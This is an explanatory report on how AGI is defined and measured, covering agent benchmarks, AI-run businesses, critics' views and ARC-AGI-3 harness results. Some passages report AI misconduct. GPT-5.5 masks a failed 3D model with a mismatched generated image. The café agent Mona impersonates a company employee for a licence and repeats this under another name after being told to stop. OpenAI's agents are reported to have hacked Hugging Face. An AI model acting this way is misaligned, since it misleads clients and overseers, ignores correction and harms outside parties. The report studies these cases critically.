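Claude Opus 5 was often far from finishing the tasks it failed, though someone who saw only the partial scores might think otherwise. Assuming it got full credit on the tasks it completed, it earned on average only about 54% of the credit on the others. Half a visa application may save a person time, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to hand over the whole job. Allowing more steps does not always help. GPT-5.5 completed the same share of tasks with 150 steps as with 500. On the original OSWorld, the best agent had reached 90.2% by August, according to Yutori's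 *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Tasks in that version take an agent fewer than 30 steps on average, compared with more than 250 in the new version, according to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*.

Task length only partly explains why agents fail. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds at about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. If failures came only from random slips, a model would complete nearly every task within a few more attempts. A model that fails the same task every time probably lacks an ability the task requires.

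Agents also fail at most projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. It describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The headline score gives no partial credit. When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These were still the top three scores in July 2026.

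Some of that rise may come from changes to the harness. The testers raised the computing budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticises the first one's work before submission. In these tests the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, both of which a professional does quickly.

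Agents also sometimes hide a failure. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show that model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

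On GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, graders prefer the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but Wiblin notes that the graders in recent rounds are AI systems. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would leave much of a job untested, because the index excludes work that requires talking to the client or waiting months for a result. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks on both tests are too self-contained to show that AI could automate a profession from end to end. On AA-Briefcase, which gives models a month's work with thousands of disordered files and conflicting demands from colleagues, Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

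### Running a business without supervision

Developers train agents mostly on work that a program can check. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This suits code, which either passes its tests or doesn't. Wiblin contrasts such clean tasks with messy ones, such as managing a company. A manager has to decide what deserves attention, and the results may take months to appear. Even then it can be hard to tell whether a decision was right, and the manager can't repeat the same situation thousands of times to see which choice works best.

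Vending-Bench 2 avoids part of this problem by simulating a vending machine business. It gives an agent $500 and measures how much money the agent makes. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, but the benchmark's developers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The models rarely stop to work out how to maximise profit. The score also measures things other than business sense. The best strategy is to bargain suppliers down to almost nothing and sell only high-margin products, and some recent models do worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

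The AI Village gives groups of agents real projects, and in more than a year the agents have achieved little. They raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Earlier models forgot what they were doing and needed people to get them back on track. Newer ones keep track of the project but spend too much time planning it.

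Andon Labs went further and put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, manages two baristas through Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating with a floor plan it had invented. It sometimes misses the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs even though the café has no way to cook them. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. After the staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's agent, Luna, copes with daily operations but does almost no long-term planning. After three months the shop's balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

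These losses are hard to interpret without knowing how a human manager would have done with the same premises and money. Most new cafés fail, as Wiblin points out, and both businesses at least function. Mona's behaviour is more informative than its accounts. A person caught impersonating one colleague would understand not to impersonate the others either.

A lack of initiative doesn't fully explain agents' failures. Later in July, after Wiblin had recorded his review, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hacking suits agents because an attempt to break in usually works or fails at once, which gives them quick feedback. They seem much worse at choosing a good course of action when they get no feedback on it for weeks.

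Wiblin says agents have moved from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. He considers their continued failure the year's only significant evidence that AGI will arrive later. No existing test can measure whether the gap between agents' performance on messy and clean work is shrinking, because the two kinds of work are so different that researchers lack a common scale for progress on them. An AI-run business that began to compete successfully with human managers would be clearer evidence, and Wiblin says it would change his mind considerably.

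### Physical skill

Text contains little information about how hard to grip an egg. A robot also has to adjust its movements many times a second, while a large language model may take seconds to answer. Robotics laboratories therefore train models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Their training examples have to come largely from robots, simulations or people who guide a robot's arms, because no archive of movements compares with the text on the internet.

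Today's agents still leave physical work to people. In the Stockholm café, an agent orders the coffee and people make it. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, so even its low scores overstate agents' ability as general workers. Waymo's driverless taxis show that machines can have impressive physical skills, but they are narrow AI, and a language-model agent cannot learn to drive as they do by reading about it.

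Under Byrnes's description, physical skill is largely a test of how efficiently a system learns. The AI does not need a body of its own, but it must be able to control an arbitrary robot after a little practice, as a person can learn to fly a drone in an afternoon. This makes the description harder to dismiss for someone who defines AGI by cognitive ability and therefore considers physical skill irrelevant.

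### What Marcus and LeCun predict

Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models lack an explicit model of the world, meaning an updatable record of which things exist and what has happened to them. They rely on statistical patterns instead, he says, so they invent facts and break down on cases that differ from their training data. Mona's floor plan is the kind of failure he expects. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as logical rules.

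Marcus has also made his view unusually easy to check. His bet with Brundage runs to the end of 2027, and one of its ten tasks is writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that no AI would be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen by 2029.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects more broadly that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size, because they predict text rather than the consequences of actions. He estimates that a young child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text, and much of what the child learns this way is never written down. He wants systems that learn from video, predict in abstract terms what each possible action would lead to, and choose actions accordingly.

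LeCun's best-known specific prediction failed. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. They may have learned from text describing similar cases, or even from discussions of his example, but he had said that the information was not in any text. The failure shows that he underestimated how much information text contains, but it doesn't refute his general view, which concerns acting in the world as well as answering questions about it.

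Sceptics have been better at identifying weaknesses than at predicting how long those weaknesses would prevent useful work. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and a year later GPT-4 was far better than its predecessors. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take a decade. By December he was calling them a powerful alien tool. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), forecasts of AGI had also moved later that autumn, just before agents improved. But Marcus's complaint that models invent facts has held for years, though such errors are rarer now.

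Enthusiasts have also been wrong. Some saw AGI in AutoGPT in 2023, but it took more than two years for agents to become good enough that most programmers would trust them with a project.

The claim that agents need continual learning could be tested more rigorously than it has been so far. Andon Labs could keep the same model in the café for a year. If the claim is right, an agent with a fixed model should improve for a few weeks as it fills its files and then stop, while a human in the same job would keep improving. The claim that a model "doesn't really understand" can't be tested in this way unless the critic names a task that requires understanding.

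### Which gaps might engineering close?

Some of these failures look like ordinary engineering problems. A harness can remind Mona of the ordering deadline and block any message sent in an employee's name. A second agent can compare a picture with the 3D file behind it, although AI judges are not yet good enough at using the software. Better files and summaries can keep a long project on track. These measures work when somebody can describe the mistake in advance. They would also supply much of what a new employee learns in the first weeks, since most of that is information about the company.

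The strongest case for a new method comes from agents' failure to learn efficiently and retain skills. Better notes would not be enough for an agent to master an unfamiliar craft or robot from a few hours' practice. Updating the model's weights during use might work, but developers would have to prevent catastrophic forgetting and find a way to check what the model had learned. LeCun and Marcus would add that the model also needs a different internal structure. They may be right, though the useful agents of late 2025 were built without one. Interactive puzzles such as ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover, test only whether a system can learn within a session.

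Poor judgement in messy work is the hardest gap to classify. A harness can make an agent review its strategy every Monday, but it can't make the agent review it well. Wiblin thinks whether this gap closes depends on how much training on checkable tasks such as coding improves a model at tasks nobody can check. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might produce a competent café manager, but otherwise agents could become superhuman programmers and remain mediocre at running a small business. The AI companies may know from their own experiments which is more likely, but as of July Wiblin had not found any published results.

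## Do existing tests of AGI agree with one another?

Whether an invented floor plan or a forgotten lesson disqualifies an agent as AGI depends on the definition. Several groups have tried to turn a definition into a test by choosing the tasks, the people to compare the AI with and a way to combine the results. Their choices differ greatly. GPT-6 Astra gets nearly full marks on one test, but most of the others have no result for it.

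### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

*Levels of AGI*, a scheme that Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, rates a system on its generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and on how well it does those tasks compared with people who have the relevant skill. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a general system is "competent AGI" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled humans, "expert AGI" if it matches the 90th, and superintelligent if it beats everyone.

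The scheme is easy to apply to a single task. Suppose a hundred professional translators and one AI system translate the same contract, and judges rank the results. The system is competent at this task if it beats 50 of the translators and expert if it beats 90. Generality is much harder to test because the scheme has no fixed list of tasks, only "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones such as judging how sure to be of an answer. Two testers who choose different tasks could therefore put the same system at different levels.

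Accounts differ even on where the scheme places existing models. According to Todd, the scheme's 2025 update rated them "emerging AGI", one level below competent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes them as "competent" narrow AI under the same scheme. These descriptions can both be right if a model beats the median professional at some kinds of writing and programming but not across the whole range of tasks. Todd thought in early 2026 that AI was still worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, but he was writing before Astra.

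*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) presents a more detailed scheme from Google DeepMind, which divides cognition into ten abilities: perception, generation of text and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on many tasks for each ability and keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. They would also give the tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults. A system might then be better than 95% of adults at reasoning but better than only 10% at learning.

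*Levels of AGI* compares models with people skilled at the task, while the newer scheme compares them with adults in general. Because most adults know little about tax law, a model could beat nine in ten of them on a tax problem and still be worse than the median tax adviser. Burnell and Kelly set no pass mark for AGI and report no model scores. They announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest evaluation gaps, including learning, which many critics consider the main thing agents lack.

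### How GPT-5 scored 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does include scores. It defines AGI as AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It scores AI in ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests are related. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

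Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the person has to infer the rule after being told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 in this domain, with full points for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half the points for induction and none for adaptation. The total score is the sum of the domain scores.

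| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

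*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, but the domain scores add up to 57%. Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage. Tasks in this domain include recalling the name of someone the system met the day before, summarising the end of a novel draft from an earlier conversation, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained that week. Both models also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which is part of memory retrieval.

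An agent that saved notes to a file could probably manage some of the storage tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that when developers use long context windows to make up for missing memory, or search tools to make up for unreliable recall, the system looks more general than it is. They add that long contexts need a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. Up to 10 points may therefore depend on whether the tester scores the model or the whole agent.

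Nobody appears to have published a score for a model later than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure is therefore weak evidence of how Astra, which OpenAI released a year after GPT-5, would score. The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone could score Astra by hand, but two graders might reach different totals.

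The total score can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also accept that weights other than 10% each could be reasonable. Although their definition refers to one well-educated adult, a total of 100% requires mastery of every domain, which would take an unusually able person. That standard is close to the composite human that Chen and colleagues warned against.

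### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI tests put much more weight on learning. They come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, a solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, and about five minutes for the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025.

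The foundation suspects that models later did well on these puzzles partly because they had trained on very similar ones. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, named the right colours for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt had no key matching numbers to colours.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short games on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity, and inside and outside.

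The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than the human. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

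Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the human on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on level 4, which earns it 0.25 for that level, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. The overall score is the average across all games.

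At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that each person can. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered including it if at least two of them completed all the levels. The baseline for a level also excludes anyone who didn't complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits if the human standard looks low, but a score of 100% clearly represents a successful player rather than an average one.

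### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the same set of private games was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ mainly in what they let Astra remember from one move to the next.

Astra generates private reasoning before it replies. The Standard harness discards this reasoning after each move, so the model keeps only what it wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and shortens the history when it grows too long, much as Codex does. A person playing under the Standard conditions would forget every thought after each move and have only a notepad to rely on.

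The Standard score therefore measures how well a model learns when it has to write down everything it will need. It is also the better score for comparing different companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra learns with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to how people use a model in ChatGPT or Codex.

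Memory made a bigger difference than extra reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that 96.7% is 34 points above Astra's best Standard score. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect in July, when OpenAI raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping its reasoning and compressing its history.

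Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the private games. TNW, which had also printed this comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger criticism from independent researchers, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. This would be a serious problem if the Provider Adapter contained advice about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so scores obtained with such help can be misleading. But the Provider Adapter changes only what the model remembers, and Astra did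 well with it on nearly all the games. The criticism therefore does little to explain the 99.9% score, but it is a good reason not to attribute that score to the model alone.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it released the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too.

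Its main reason is that the games are limited. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most take a person only a few minutes, so they cannot show whether a system could learn to run a café or speak Portuguese, as ARC Prize's definition would require. Forrester adds that what Astra learns in a game "dies with the run". ARC Prize also designs each new version of its test around tasks that people still find easy and AI finds hard. On this approach, the best sign of AGI would be that ARC Prize could no longer find such tasks.

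Two tests can give the same ability very different weight. Hendrycks and colleagues count the kind of abstract reasoning in ARC-AGI as part of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 7 points out of 10. A model that was perfect at on-the-spot reasoning but otherwise no better than GPT-5 would score 60% overall, compared with GPT-5's 57%. Yet a gain in this ability might take a model most of the way from failure to success on ARC-AGI-3.

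### The economic criterion

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it does not include a test. To build one, somebody would have to list the work people do for pay, estimate its value and compare AI with human workers on each item. The result would still depend on whether the test counted tasks or jobs. If an economy had ten jobs, each made up of ten equally valuable tasks, and an AI outperformed people at only nine of the tasks in every job, it would outperform them at 90% of the work but could not take over any of the jobs.

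Todd thinks the criterion is met only if employers would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job, and he considered it clearly unmet in early 2026. AGI Society lists scores that OpenAI reported for Astra on several newer benchmarks, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Neither score estimates the share of paid work that Astra does better than people.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value from their definition of AGI because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could meet their definition of AGI and still be too expensive to replace many workers.

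### One system under each test

Astra prompted Brockman and Huang to say AGI had arrived, and it has results on several of the relevant tests. It is no longer the newest model. In late October 2026, Google said its Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

AGI Society compared it with a longer list of proposals and concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Some proposals need a robot. In the coffee test, for example, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. The table below also includes "competent AGI", the first of four stages that Forrester defined in August 2025.

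| Test or definition | What counts as passing | Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Judges cannot reliably tell it from a person | Not measured | Judges took the older GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not measured | No fixed list of tasks |
| Google DeepMind's ten abilities | No pass mark | Not measured | No model scores in the March 2026 announcement |
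| Ten-domain AGI score | 100% | Not measured | The latest score is 57%, for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Human-level efficiency in new games | Not met | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Human-level efficiency in new games | Met | 99.9% |
| Chollet's standard in full | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not measured | ARC-AGI-3 covers only short games |
| Economic criterion in OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not measured | No test covers most paid work |
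| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | At least eight tasks | Not met | One or two, by Marcus's count |
| Stage-one "competent AGI" | Works in a specific domain under close supervision | Met | Astra wrote its own tools during games and learned within a session |

Forrester's verdict is an expert judgement without a numerical score, and its standard is low. A system that works in one domain under close supervision could count as narrow AI under most other definitions. Forrester considers Astra's self-learning "just barely" sufficient and its collaboration with people even weaker.

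Astra is listed as "not measured" on the economic criterion, but it would probably fall short. If physical work counts, a model without a robot body cannot outperform people at most of that work. If only computer work counts, results on long office tasks and freelance projects suggest that agents are still some way off, though most of those results come from other models. The missing ten-domain score would be easier to obtain, since a few people could test Astra on the published tasks. Its score for memory storage would be especially informative.

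### Do the scores at least rise together?

The choice of test would matter less if the systems that did best on one also did best on the others. Among humans, those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. A single weighted combination of scores typically captures 40–60% of the variation between people.

Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models, using published scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single combination of the four scores captured 92% of the variation. For four models released from September 2024 onwards, it captured only 64%. He suggests that newer models differ more in their strengths because some are specialised in long chains of reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are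 far too few to confirm this. The 92% may also be misleadingly high, because later models were better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which alone makes scores rise together.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 did not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or at practical tasks such as extracting names from text. The study predates ARC-AGI-3, whose games might be a better guide to how well agents work. LMArena is also an imperfect standard, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one.

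Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure generality directly, as performance across many tasks, instead of trying to measure intelligence. They warn that an average is not enough, because one system may fail only at the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails at some trivial ones. They therefore plot success rate against difficulty and treat a system as more general if its successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale. But a weak system that managed only the easiest tasks would also have a small spread, so the measure needs a separate score for ability. People would also have to agree on a representative sample of tasks, which is the problem *Levels of AGI* left open.

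### How forecasts depend on the definition

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AGI with different criteria. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90% accuracy, outscore three quarters of students on a school mathematics exam, and explore an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do very well on a broad set of exam questions and programming problems.

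On July 26, 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so most of the four-year gap probably comes from the criteria, and the model car requirement is an obvious candidate. Language models passed the level of the mathematics exam long ago, but the earlier date may include time for somebody to show that one system meets all the conditions.

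The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which requires AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May, the panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimate of the date was 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 2047.

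This is about 18 years after the later Metaculus date, even though the institute's definition requires no robot. The word "every" probably explains part of the difference, since a single profession that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years. But different people made the forecasts, and the institute's panel might also have given later dates than the Metaculus forecasters did on the Metaculus questions. All three forecasts predate Astra.

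Todd prefers to forecast particular abilities instead of AGI. In early 2026 he gave about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research and development would exist before 2029, and he thought revenue trends pointed to AI that could do a wide range of jobs by 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from AI that can do all of AI research without human help, which they say could arrive before or after AGI. Forecasts of when AI could automate AI research are more useful for judging how fast AI might improve than any of the dates for AGI.

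## Why is a sharp line hard to draw, and does it matter?

Even if everyone used the same definition of AGI, they would probably still disagree about which system met it first. Ability comes in degrees and has many dimensions, people's abilities vary, and a model's results depend on its harness and budget. Each of these causes a different problem, some easier to solve than others.

### A series of slightly better models

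The problem of degree is an old one that philosophers call the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So it appears that no amount of sand is a heap.

The same argument works for AI. Imagine a row of models, numbered 0 to 1,000, and a broad list of 1,000 tasks. Model 0 can do none of the tasks, and each later model can do one more than the model before it.

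1. Model 0 is not AGI.
2. If a model is not AGI, the next model isn't either, because one task in a thousand is too small a difference to matter.
3. Therefore model 1,000 is not AGI.

Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, since model 1,000 can do everything on the list. The same reasoning, started from the other end, implies that model 0 is AGI. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning. Some, such as Timothy Williamson, think there is a last model in the row that is not AGI, but that nobody can know which. Others think the label "AGI" becomes gradually more accurate along the row, or that there is no fact about whether the models in the middle are AGI. All of them can accept that the two ends of the row are clear cases. The paradox is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone could name the exact model at which AGI begins, but not to deny that AGI differs from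 narrow AI.

A definition can avoid the paradox by setting a number, such as 900 tasks. The number would be arbitrary, since model 899 is almost as good as model 900. But companies release models in steps larger than one task. If one release could do 300 of the tasks and the next could do 950, people who preferred 600, 750 or 900 as the threshold would all agree on which model crossed it.

### Adding up uneven abilities

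In the imaginary row, each model can do everything the previous one can. Real models are jagged, so one may be far better than another at mathematics but worse at remembering last week's conversation. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. With jagged progress, it could meet some definitions long before others. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) similarly criticises researchers for treating intelligence as a more or less linear measure. It describes a future model that can do almost any single cognitive task as well as a human but would be useless in an office.

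Any overall score for a jagged system depends on the rule for combining its scores in different domains. Suppose system A scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, long-term memory, while system B scores 85 in all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 90 | 85 |
| Arithmetic mean, 30% of the weight on memory | 70 | 85 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 85 |
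| Minimum | 0 | 85 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. A scores higher than B only on the plain average. If AGI required a score of 80, A would qualify under the plain average but fall far short under the last two rules.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati of the Saudi university KAUST, proposes replacing the plain average because it lets great strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Fourati uses a mean with an adjustable exponent *p*, which for ten scores is ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*). This is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. System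 A would score about 38 and system B would stay at 85.

Fourati's measure penalizes gaps without reducing every uneven system to zero, but it depends on some arbitrary choices. The formula is undefined when a score is zero and *p* is negative, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. System A's geometric mean is 25 if that number is a millionth of full marks and 50 if it is a thousandth, although no test could detect either amount of memory.

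The way the domains are divided matters too. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories and 40% for retrieving them, so merging the two would give 20% and no zero. Fourati shows that splitting a domain can have the opposite effect. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% when he takes a weighted geometric mean of its parts. He also notes that GPT-5's overall score of 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by coincidence.

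Human cases suggest that neither the average nor the minimum is right. A deaf mathematician would score close to zero in auditory processing, so the minimum rule would imply that she lacked general intelligence. But someone who could not form new memories could not hold most jobs, however high her average. People seem to treat some abilities as more essential than others, while both rules treat all ten domains alike. A more careful definition could list the essential abilities and set a threshold for each. One commenter on *AGI is Here* doubted that this would help, because in a complex space even a crisp definition becomes complex and therefore vague.

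### Which people, and which version of the system?

Definitions that compare AI with people need to specify which people, and what tools and how much time they get. An adult with a calculator, a search engine and a free week will solve far more tax problems than the same adult in an exam room. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools that "human-level" is not a fixed standard.

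The standard also moves. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls humans "a moving target" because they switch to other work as AI makes some tasks cheap. Under the economic criterion in OpenAI's charter, an AI could therefore stop counting as AGI without becoming less capable. For example, an AI that outperforms people at tasks that make up 60% of the value of all work would qualify, but it would no longer qualify if the price of those tasks fell until they made up only 30%.

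The system being compared also varies. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The budget can matter as much as the harness. If an agent solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, the agent will solve the problem 97% of the time when given ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Whether it reaches a 50% threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the budget allows.

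Todd disagrees with people who say that current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only a suitable harness, because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. He adds that building the right harness is a large part of the challenge, so AGI does not exist until somebody has done it. People who report scores can at least remove this source of confusion by stating the harness and the budget.

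### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

Majumdar states several of these points mathematically. In his framework, a claim that an agent is AGI is incomplete unless it specifies a set of tasks, how often each task comes up (the task distribution), a measure of performance, and a budget for computing power, memory, time and tools. Given these, an agent is AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a set level of performance on a large share of the tasks (such as 95%). Other axioms cover learning during a task, transferring what it learned to new tasks, using tools and judging its own chance of success.

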